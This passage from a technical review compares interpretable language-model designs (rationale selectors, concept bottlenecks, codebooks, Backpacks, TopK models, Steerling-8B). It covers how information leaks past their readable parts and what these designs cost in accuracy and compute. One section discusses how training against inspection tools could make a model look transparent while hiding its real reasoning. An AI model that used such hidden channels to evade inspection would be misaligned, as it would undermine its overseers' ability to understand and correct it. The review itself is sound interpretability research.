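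FRESH prevents the selector and predictor from developing a code together, because the selection is fixed before the predictor's training begins. But its importance scores come from a classifier that has read the full text and learned the task. If that classifier gives a comma a high score because the comma's hidden state contains information about the whole sentence, FRESH may select the comma. The predictor can also learn any pattern that happens to distinguish selections taken from positive texts from those taken from negative texts. The method does not show why a word received a high score.

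Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that the choice of scores used to select text can greatly affect FRESH's performance. When FRESH kept 2 percent of each film review, its F1 (out of 100) was 87.9 with attention weights multiplied by their gradients, but only 59.7 with integrated gradients, another common method. Standard tests of the scores' faithfulness did not reliably predict which would work best. Of 36 correlations between those tests and FRESH's performance, only four were statistically significant.

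### Words that predict the label for the wrong reason

A selector can also mislead without hiding anything, by choosing words that merely tend to accompany the right answer. In an example from *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), passages about a beer's taste or overall quality may predict its smell rating just as well as the passage about smell.

The solution requires data from several environments, such as different brands of beer. In a toy version, the passages on smell, taste and the overall verdict are each either good or bad. In the first environment, half the beers have a good smell passage, and each of the three passages predicts the smell rating with 90 percent accuracy. In the second, 60 percent of the beers have a good smell passage. A good smell passage still means a 90 percent chance of a good smell rating, but the chance rises to 91.2 percent for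 a good taste passage and 92.6 percent for a good overall verdict. Only the smell passage, which determines the rating, gives the same chance in both environments.

To use this difference, they train two predictors on the selected words and tell only one of them which environment each text comes from. The selector minimizes

$$L_{\text{without}} + \lambda\, f\big(L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}\big)$$

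where the two losses belong to the predictors without and with this information, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $f$ is an increasing function such as ReLU. If knowing the brand improves the prediction, the selected words don't have a stable meaning, and the selector pays for it. Chang and colleagues report that this removed false correlations and brought rationales closer to human judgements. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same method to classifiers that detect toxic language.

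The method needs someone to choose suitable environments, and it would not catch the comma code. If a comma means "positive" for every brand, knowing the brand doesn't improve the prediction, so the selection passes the method's test. The method also changes the model instead of explaining it better. If a model does use a passage about taste to predict smell, a rationale that selects that passage is correct and reveals a flaw in the model.

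### Correlations that training creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that training a selector and predictor together can create false correlations even when the data contain none. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the rating. If an untrained selector happens to pick a full stop in 30 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, 60 percent of the selected full stops come from positive reviews. The predictor then learns to treat a full stop as a slightly positive sign. This trains the selector to pick full stops from more of the positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

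In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10 percent of the words in a review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contained little information about the rating.

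This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews than on its training examples, so it may have memorized them. The second was not trained on fragments, so its low score may understate how much information they contain.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker, another selector that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. The attacker usually succeeded against the ordinary design. For example, if the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Some of its successes may have been legitimate, though, because a favourable review can also contain real criticism.

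They then improved the predictor by training it to give both classes equal probability whenever it saw the attacker's selections. This should not destroy its ability to recognize real praise. Suppose the attacker finds praise in negative reviews as often as the selector finds it in positive ones. Then the target probability of a positive review is 100 percent for half the training examples with praise and 50 percent for the other half, so the predictor learns a probability of 75 percent. If praise is rarer in negative reviews, the probability is higher.

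After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time. Agreement with human rationales, measured as F1, rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in nine tests on beer reviews. For hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent. So the original model was almost always right, even though it mostly selected different words from the ones people chose. All the text experiments used a single random starting point, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

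### Performance on unfamiliar text

If selectors rely on accidental features of their training data, they should do worse when the type of text changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this with six collections of reviews, divided into two groups of three. They trained models on each collection and tested them on the other two in its group, which gives 12 combinations. They compared each selector with a full-text model built on the same type of network, an LSTM for HardKuma and BERT for FRESH. The table gives F1 scores for one group, with FRESH using the importance scores that worked best overall.

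| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM | HardKuma | BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | Full film reviews | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Film review sentences | Yelp reviews | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Full film reviews | Film review sentences | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| Full film reviews | Yelp reviews | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp reviews | Film review sentences | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
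| Yelp reviews | Full film reviews | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

The other group was Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. On these reviews, HardKuma stayed within 2 points of the LSTM, and FRESH scored 0.7 to 5.5 points below BERT.

Chrysostomou and Aletras found no significant difference from the full-text model in 9 of the 12 combinations for HardKuma and 5 for FRESH. They conclude that such models can be used on new kinds of text with little loss of performance. This fits many of the results, but not those for the models trained on Yelp. With only five training runs per model, the tests could also have missed differences of a few points.

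On average, HardKuma scored 2.6 points below the full-text model on familiar text and 2.2 points below it on unfamiliar text, so the gap did not widen on unfamiliar text. FRESH's average gap grew from 2.9 to 5.4 points, mostly because of the models trained on Yelp.

These results are some evidence against heavy reliance on accidental words, but they can't rule out a code. A selector that can detect praise in a new kind of text can also signal it there by selecting a comma.

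### What people learn from rationales

Users often need a rationale to help them decide whether to trust an answer. Zheng and colleagues tested a more basic use, whether people could predict what a selector would choose. They first replaced single words in film review sentences with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and considered only cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. In a sample of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 had preserved the sentiment.

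The rationale changed in 33.5 percent of cases for HardKuma and 22.6 percent for the REINFORCE selector. Usually the change added or removed only one word. But for HardKuma, more than 70 percent of these changes involved a word other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples of a model's selections. They had to match rationales to sentences in 20 more pairs, each containing an original sentence and an altered version. They were right in 45 of 80 attempts, about as often as if they had guessed. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't understand the selector. But the test was very demanding because the sentences in each pair differed by only one word. Someone could fail it and still know roughly which words the model tends to choose.

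Jain and colleagues also asked the people who classified texts from rationales to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. On questions about a passage, where FRESH's continuous passages had helped people only slightly more than random ones, average confidence was 2.78 with FRESH's passages and 2.85 with random ones. With passages from the REINFORCE selector, people were only 57 percent accurate, but their average confidence was higher, at 2.90.

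## Information that bypasses the readable part

A selector, which chooses the input tokens that a predictor sees, can encode the answer in that choice, for example by keeping a comma. A network with a readable hidden state may be able to do something similar. None of the designs makes the whole model readable, so information can also reach the prediction through the unreadable parts.

| Design | Readable part | What stays opaque |
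|---|---|---|
| Codebooks on attention heads | The codes each head adds | Feed-forward updates; meanings spread over several codes |
| Backpack | Sense vectors and their contributions to the logits | The transformer that computes the weights |
| TopK model | The active units in all but the last two layers | What differences in a unit's strength mean; the last two layers |
| Steerling-8B | Up to 32 named concepts per token | Up to 128 discovered concepts per token; the leftover term; the transformer underneath |

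In a codebook model, the dense feed-forward updates let less information bypass the codes than they seem to, because only attention moves information between tokens. If every attention head has a codebook, all the information a token's state holds about the rest of the text arrived as codes, and the feed-forward steps can only rework that information together with the token itself. If the codebooks come after the feed-forward steps instead, attention can carry dense vectors between tokens. Meanings spread over several codes are a harder problem, because with 100 codes active at once, a reader would have 4,950 pairs to check.

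In the largest Backpack, 124 million of the 170 million parameters belong to the opaque transformer that weights each sense. The last two layers of a TopK model can mix information from the whole text into dense states just before the prediction. Steerling-8B's concept layer holds only about 4 percent of its parameters, and the rest of the network determines which concepts become active.

### How concept scores carry extra information

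Concept leakage happens when the model's score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the concept's true label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_i$ is the score, $C_i$ is the true label, and $Y$ is the answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an image classifier whose concepts, "fur" and "tail", apply equally to cats and dogs. Suppose the model scores cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and dogs 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. The model detects both concepts correctly in both animals, but the next layer can distinguish cats from dogs by which score is higher. Lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.93 adds only about 0.02 nats to the concept loss, while the loss on the answer can fall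 from 0.69 nats, the loss from random guessing, to almost zero.

Havasi and colleagues tested several models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Some models passed on each concept's probability, while others passed on only a yes or no.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct (%) | Species correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, concept loss weighted by 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
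| Probabilities, concept loss weighted by 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Yes or no | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Yes or no, each concept predicted with knowledge of the earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The 0.1 percent figure looks worse than it is, because a single mistake among 112 concepts counts as a failure. Still, the model evidently didn't need correct concepts to identify the species. Replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones lowered the accuracy of models trained jointly on probabilities, because it erased the extra information in the predictions.

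Information can still bypass the readable part when the two halves of the model are trained separately, even though the concept network then has no reason to help with the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, using images that contained neither, so the correct output was always "no". A second network then judged from these outputs whether the digit was odd or even, and was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could do this because the first network's exact probabilities still varied with the image.

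Another experiment used data with three independent concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The model had units for only two of them. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. With only the true labels of two concepts, the highest possible AUC is 0.875, because the third concept decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. The model reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept.

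### Attempts to stop leakage

Passing on only a yes or no limits each concept to one bit, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad-hoc information bottleneck. This removes any information carried by the difference between 0.95 and 0.93, but information can still get through in other ways. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts together captured more about the images than one might expect. The same could be true of a set of codes.

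Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units, which recovered the accuracy lost when the list of concepts was incomplete. Correcting the concepts still improved the answers, but the side channel is unreadable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore removes the whole side channel at random during training, to encourage the model to use the concepts where it can.

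Extra units do not guarantee clean concepts either. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their three-concept model, the new unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units still carried information about one another. Making the units uncorrelated was not enough, because uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. Suppose a named concept's activation is 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and a discovered concept is active only when the named one is at 0.5. Their correlation is zero, although the first completely determines the second.

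This matters for Steerling-8B because its independence loss penalizes only linear correlation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that this is the right kind of independence for a model with a linear output layer. The argument is reasonable for adding up contributions to logits, but it doesn't guarantee that each concept contains only what its name suggests. The paper acknowledges this, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution would be calculated exactly, but part of it could come from gender, which the name doesn't mention.

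Replacing predicted concepts with correct labels limited leakage, but only until Guide Labs phased out the replacement. The model can also vary where in a passage a concept becomes active. In a 150-token passage, the choice of a single position can carry about 7 bits.

### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6 percent of the species, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3 percent.

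Espinosa Zarlenga's condition is that people can still improve the answer by correcting the concepts. Many models with side channels don't meet this condition when the concepts are incomplete. The proposed remedy is an extra loss that trains the model to give the right answer after someone has inserted the correct concepts. With this loss, even the model with 500 unlabelled units responded well to corrections.

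In the model with leakage, the unlabelled units must decide many of the predictions, since they account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Judged by its largest weights, though, this model seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two versions of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. This comparison ignores the other 517 inputs, and hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

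The practical case for letting information bypass the readable part is strong. A partial explanation of an accurate model is often more useful than a complete explanation of an inaccurate one, as long as people know how much the partial explanation leaves out.

### Testing how much the model relies on unread information

For codebooks, the number of possible code combinations sets a firm upper limit on how much information can pass through a layer. Continuous activations have no comparably tight limit, so researchers have to remove or replace the unread part and see what changes.

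Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel, which carries information that bypasses the concepts. They replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input and report the percentage of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel even when they didn't need it, as when adding two handwritten digits that the concepts already identified.

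Debot and Marra then penalized differences between predictions made with and without the side channel. In a linear model that classified photographs of faces, accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, and the largest weights for predicting whether a person was young shifted from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair.

A linear model may need a side channel even if its list of concepts is complete. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts gives the right answer in all four cases, so the model has to store the combination somewhere else. Steerling-8B also has a linear output layer, so it may need its discovered concepts or leftover term to represent combinations of named concepts.

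Guide Labs tested the leftover term in two ways. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. The later paper gives 85.1 percent after the main training run and 87.6 percent after the second. For a given word, the measure is

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{discovered}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{discovered}| + |\text{leftover}|}$$

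where each term is that part's contribution to the word's logit.

A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the concepts determine the prediction. Suppose the known concepts add 9 to the logits of both "cake" and "bread", while the leftover term adds 1 to "cake" and subtracts 1 from "bread". The concepts account for 90 percent of the contribution to each word, but the leftover term alone makes "cake" about seven times as likely as "bread".

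Removing the leftover term is a better test because it would expose a case like this. Guide Labs reports that removing it had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that it contributes little on those tasks. But many of these benchmarks only require the model to choose among a few answers, which may take less information than writing text. The test also kept the discovered concepts, which count towards the 84 percent although they have no names. A test of how much people can read would have to remove them too.

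The leftover term seems to matter more during training. Smaller models trained without it from the start performed so much worse that Guide Labs decided to keep it.

With the leftover term included, the parts always add up to the original hidden state, so deleting the concept layer and connecting the transformer directly to the output matrix would not change the finished model's output in normal use. Editing a concept's activation changes the output only if the leftover term stays fixed, because recalculating that term after the edit would cancel the change. The concepts' influence on ordinary text therefore depends more on how training shaped the hidden state than on the layer's position.

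### Can training on labels create false transparency?

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training activations to match concept labels. It calls this an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", an informal name for training a model on the output of the tools people use to inspect it. The danger is that training improves the tool's output without changing the model's behaviour. The post suggests that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post is a short request for expert opinions and presents no experiment.

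The comparison is only partly fair. The technique is most dangerous when a model can gain by hiding something, for example if training penalizes it whenever a detector finds signs of deception. Steerling-8B's labels mostly describe the topic or tone of a passage, and the concept loss doesn't reward the model for hiding either. But the second half of the objection is sound, because the concept loss rewards the model for detecting cooking in a recipe, not for using the cooking concept to predict the next word. Other parts of the training have to encourage the model to use the concept.

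The strongest reply is that the concept vectors affect what the model writes. Editing them to steer the model made the chosen concepts much more prominent on average, even before Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to steering.

This leaves open how much the concepts matter when nobody edits them. Steering acts inside the transformer, so some of the effect may reach the output through the discovered concepts or the leftover term. A network without a bottleneck can also learn to respond to edits. Espinosa Zarlenga taught an ordinary bird classifier with no concept loss to do this by assigning a concept to each of 22 neurons and training the classifier to answer correctly when the concepts' true values replaced the neurons' own.

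Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to edits while its side channel still carries much of the information about the answer. Suppose a classifier gives restaurant reviews the score

$$3 \times \text{good food} + 5 \times \text{hidden unit} - 4$$

where both inputs are 0 or 1 and a positive score means a positive review. If both are 1, the score is 4, which corresponds to a 98 percent probability of a positive review. Switching off "good food" lowers the score to 1 and the probability to 73 percent, so the edit clearly has an effect. But whenever the two inputs disagree, the classification follows the hidden unit.

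Fixing the hidden unit at 0.5 would reveal this, because the classification would then follow "good food" and change in every review where the two had conflicted. The equivalent test for Steerling-8B would be to fix the discovered concepts and the leftover term at their average values and count how often the predicted word changes.

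## The cost in perplexity, accuracy and computation

Leaving out the leftover term would have made Steerling-8B predict entirely through concepts. Guide Labs tried this in a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the concept layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most sensible of four endings for a short passage, so guessing scores 25 percent, and removing the term eliminated almost half of the model's lead over guessing. Other constraints raise the loss by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a nat, depending partly on which ordinary model serves as the baseline.

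### Losses side by side

The table compares each readable model with the baseline its developers used. Tamkin and colleagues report losses, while Hewitt and colleagues and Takahashi and colleagues report perplexities, so for each model the other measure is calculated from the one reported. Because the rows use different texts and tokenizers, only the increase in loss is worth comparing between them.

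| Readable model | Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss | Increase | Baseline perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks on attention heads, 8 codes | Same 410M model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 2.41 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 64 codes | As above | 2.41 | 2.55 | 0.14 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Codebooks after feed-forward steps, 100 codes | As above | 2.41 | 3.03 | 0.62 | 11.1 | 20.7 |
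| Grouped codebooks after feed-forward steps, 16 × 64 codes | As above | 2.41 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 8 codes, one layer | Same 21M model, fine-tuned on children's stories | 1.57 | 1.66 | 0.09 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Codebook after feed-forward step, 100 codes, one layer | As above | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M, same web text | 3.01 | 3.00 | −0.005 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
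| TopK, 24 layers, 2,048 units | Ordinary model of the same shape | 2.23 | 2.45 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Steerling-8B | None of the same size and data | – | 2.72 | – | – | At most 15.2 |

Steerling-8B's figure is an upper bound because the exact loss of a diffusion model is impractical to compute. Guide Labs tried four ways of estimating it on smaller models, and the results differed by up to a nat.

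An increase of 0.33 nats raises perplexity by 39 percent. Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary 160-million-parameter model from the same series, which had a loss of 2.72. Restricting each head to eight codes therefore raised the loss about as much as replacing the 410-million-parameter model with one less than half its size. Next-token accuracy fell from 50.5 to 46.7 percent, a drop of 3.8 percentage points, or about 7.5 percent of the original accuracy.

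On the children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues' fine-tuned codebook model had a loss of 1.66, compared with 1.57 for a model given the same fine-tuning without codebooks. The original model's loss was 1.82 before this fine-tuning, so using it as the baseline would wrongly suggest that codebooks reduce the loss. The feed-forward codebook with 100 codes also reached 1.57, although the same setting gave the worst result in the 24-layer model. The stories model has only one layer, so it has no later codebooks to compound the error.

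### Where the cost comes from

If loss rises mainly because too few codes or units are active, allowing more of them should remove most of the increase. This is partly true of codebooks, where going from 8 to 64 codes per head removed 58 percent of the increase but also made the bottleneck much looser.

It made much less difference in TopK models. Takahashi and colleagues varied the number of active units in an eight-layer model whose states have 1,024 units.

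| Active units | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 |
| 16 | 17.32 |
| 32 | 16.55 |
| 64 | 16.13 |
| 128 | 15.91 |
| 256 | 15.89 |
| 512 | 15.81 |
| All (ordinary model) | 14.67 |

With half the units active, the model still had about four-fifths of the extra loss that it had with 64 active. Most of the extra loss must therefore come from something other than the limit on active units. One possible cause is that the model discards negative values, which an ordinary model can use. Takahashi and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the entries furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. The table also shows that cutting the list of active units from 512 to 64, which makes it easier to read, raised perplexity by only 2 percent.

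The last layers matter more. With no dense layers at the end, the same model had a perplexity of 19.40. One dense layer lowered it to 17.06 and two lowered it to 16.13, but Takahashi and colleagues did not try three.

Widening the TopK model's hidden state also lowered perplexity, to 12.32 with 2,048 units and 10.16 with 4,096, but 8,192 units gave no further improvement (10.28). The TopK model with 2,048 units predicts better than an ordinary model with 1,024, and Takahashi and colleagues call this trade-off between sparsity and model size favourable. However, an ordinary model with 2,048 units has a lower perplexity still, 11.22.

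Adding senses to a Backpack lowers perplexity most when it has few. Hewitt and colleagues trained medium-sized Backpacks for half the usual number of steps. Going from one sense to four lowered perplexity from 38.6 to 29.3 and added only 1.3 million parameters to a 74-million-parameter model. Perplexity was 26.0 with 16 senses and 24.1 with 64. Going from 16 to 64 added about 20 million parameters and left people four times as many vectors per word to interpret.

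Some training choices affect a model's readability without visibly worsening its predictions. Guide Labs compared two small models that differed in how long training replaced predicted concepts with the correct labels. The score for how well concept vectors matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the replacement rate fell to zero during the main run, but reached about 3.7 when the rate stayed at one half. Loss and benchmark results were the same. Training Steerling-8B to respond to steering also had little effect on performance, with no score across five benchmarks moving by more than 1.6 percentage points.

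### Benchmark scores

Average loss can hide large changes in what a model can do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest TopK model and its ordinary counterpart.

| Test | Guessing | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 25 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
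| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun or blank refers to) | 50 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | About 0 | 38.8 | 35.1 |

The TopK model scored 31 points lower than the ordinary model on ARC-Easy's science questions, and on both ARC-Easy and HellaSwag it lost more than three-quarters of the ordinary model's lead over guessing. It held up on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the ordinary model was already close to guessing there, so the score could not fall much further. Takahashi and colleagues describe these differences as "just a few points" and conclude that sparsity does not materially degrade performance, which is wrong for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag.

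The scores are also much lower than the perplexity would suggest. An ordinary 24-layer model with half the width had slightly worse perplexity than this TopK model (11.76 against 11.63), yet it answered 56.3 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Perhaps the TopK constraint does more harm on text unlike the training data. In support of this, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.7 to 22.0, while perplexity on educational web pages like those used for training rose by only a quarter. But the benchmark results may also be faulty. In the experiments on active units and dense layers, several models with different settings have identical scores on all six tests, which looks like a copying error. Someone should rerun the tests before drawing firm conclusions about what TopK models can't do.

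The largest Backpack did better than its baseline on LAMBADA (37.5 against 34.9 percent) but worse on BLiMP (76.3 against 81.9), which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The two smaller Backpacks showed the same pattern. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain why. Summing vectors from earlier words might make it easier to repeat a word from the passage, which would help on LAMBADA, but this is a guess.

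### Does the cost grow with model size?

For TopK models, it grows with depth. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, over ordinary models of the same shape.

| Layers | 1,024 units | 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Width made almost no difference to the gap between the TopK and ordinary models. At both widths, the ordinary model with eight layers predicted text better than the TopK model with 24. This is a bad sign for larger models, which usually have more layers, although going from 16 to 24 layers widened the gap less than going from 8 to 16.

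Backpacks also did worse relative to transformers as they grew larger. The smallest Backpack, with 40 million parameters, had a perplexity of 31.5, against 34.4 for a transformer like the one that computes its weights. The middle-sized Backpack had a perplexity of 23.5, against 24.5. The Backpack's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.04 nats, and then to almost nothing at 170 million parameters. Its deficit on BLiMP grew from 2.2 to 5.6 points. Three sizes, with one model of each, are too few to extrapolate from, and Backpacks took longer to converge, so longer training might have helped the largest one. Hewitt and colleagues say it is fundamentally uncertain whether Backpacks remain competitive at larger scales.

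Guide Labs claims that the cost of its concept layer does not grow. It trained ordinary models and models with concepts at four compute budgets each, and fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ at each budget $C$:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster as compute grows. For models that generate text from left to right, $\alpha$ was 0.060 without concepts and 0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was 0.053 without concepts and 0.072 with them. Guide Labs calls these differences, along with similar ones in the best model size for each compute budget, a "small, fixed" offset.

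Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss of the ordinary left-to-right models by about 13 percent and that of the models with concepts by about 15 percent. If these trends continued, the gap in nats would shrink and eventually reverse, so that adding concepts would improve prediction. Guide Labs doesn't believe this would happen. It attributes the steeper curve to using the same list of concepts at every size. The concept layer takes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model, which leaves that model unusually weak. The paper only plots the losses and does not report the gap in nats.

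Guide Labs describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Extending the simple curve that far predicted a loss of 2.25, well below the actual 2.72. A more flexible curve, which levels off at a minimum loss, predicted 2.61. That is reasonably close, but it concerns only models with concepts. The results suggest that the cost doesn't grow over the range tested, but its size at 8 billion parameters is unknown.

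### Steerling-8B and its peers

There is no ordinary model that is otherwise identical, so the closest comparison is with models of similar size from other companies and institutes, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The first column of figures is the average over the seven tests that Guide Labs chose, and the second is the average without the two mathematics tests.

| Model | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
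|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of its peers on average. The peers' mean is 57.8, so this is roughly right, but Steerling-8B trails the best of them by nearly 16 points. It beats the two weakest only because of the mathematics tests, and ranks last without them. Guide Labs emphasized mathematics in the second training run. Once all the models had been trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of tests, while five peers averaged between 27.9 and 55.4, with a mean of 45.4.

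The concept layer may have little to do with this. Steerling-8B had less compute, and Guide Labs also found mistakes in its main training run. The run hid too many of the tokens in its late stages, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its best. It also included too little mathematics and code. The second run repaired much of the damage. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of compute, data and the diffusion method.

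### Equal parameters, equal compute or equal data

How a Backpack compares with its baseline depends on what is held equal. The largest Backpack and its baseline were trained on the same 52 billion tokens and had nearly the same perplexity, so the Backpack structure doesn't seem to worsen perplexity when training data is equal. However, the Backpack had 37 percent more parameters, nearly all of them in the network that generates its sense vectors.

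Skianis and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters, about 70 million. Their figures imply a perplexity of about 21.1 for the ordinary transformer and 24.6 for the Backpack, a difference of 0.15 nats. Neither study matched compute. Since a Backpack takes about 1.4 times as long to process a text, an ordinary transformer of the baseline's size could train on about 1.4 times as much text in the same time, which would probably give it a lower perplexity than the Backpack.

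Comparing models at equal parameters is most useful to someone short of memory, at equal compute to someone with a fixed budget, and at equal data to someone running out of good text. CoCoMix looks best at equal data, since it needed fewer training tokens than an ordinary model, but its inserted vectors double the number of positions its later layers process. MoWE matched its baseline on computation per token but not on parameters.

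Codebook models look worse when their parameter counts include the codes. By that count, the larger model with eight codes per head is four times the size of the ordinary model with the same loss.

The published comparisons for other designs are narrower. The result that CB-LLM matches an ordinary model covers only text classification. PRISM's clustering losses have a small effect, but this result comes from comparing two versions of PRISM, so it doesn't measure how much the prototypes themselves affect performance.

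### Speed and memory

Codebooks slow a model down considerably because every head must compare its output with 10,000 codes. Tamkin and colleagues measured tokens generated per second on one A100 graphics processor. They also tried FAISS, a software library that finds the most similar vectors without computing every comparison in full.

| Model | No codebooks | Codebooks | Codebooks with FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
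| 70 million parameters | 57.5 | 27.9 | 37.4 |
| 410 million parameters | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

The larger model took 3.2 times as long per token with codebooks, or 2.1 times as long with FAISS. The comparisons need only one multiplication per token for each number in the codebooks, which are smaller than the model, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain a threefold slowdown. Running 384 separate searches is probably inefficient, and if so, better software could help. Tamkin and colleagues consider the models fast enough for real-time use and expect further improvements. At 16 bits per number, the codes take up about 0.5 gigabytes, in addition to the model's 0.8.

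Backpacks took about 1.4 times as long as their baselines at all three sizes, roughly in line with their extra parameters. After training, users can save some of this time by storing the sense vectors in a table instead of recomputing them. The table for the largest model would need about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 0.09 gigabytes for the network that generates the vectors. But the graphics processor's memory only has to hold the vectors for words in the current text, which take up at most 13 megabytes for a text of 512 tokens.

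TopK models could in principle run faster than ordinary ones, because when only 64 of 2,048 units are active, a layer could skip 97 percent of the weights that multiply its input. Takahashi and colleagues report no measurements of speed or memory, and they warn that selecting the largest values might itself add noticeable overhead in very large models.

Steerling-8B's concept layer is comparatively small, at about 4 percent of the model's parameters, partly because Guide Labs compressed the vectors of the 101,196 discovered concepts. Storing them in full would take 414 million numbers, but the model builds them from two smaller matrices with 27 million in total. In a smaller test model, this compression had no measurable effect on prediction, but it lowered the concepts' share of the logits from about 90 percent to 80 percent, so more of each prediction came from the unreadable leftover term.
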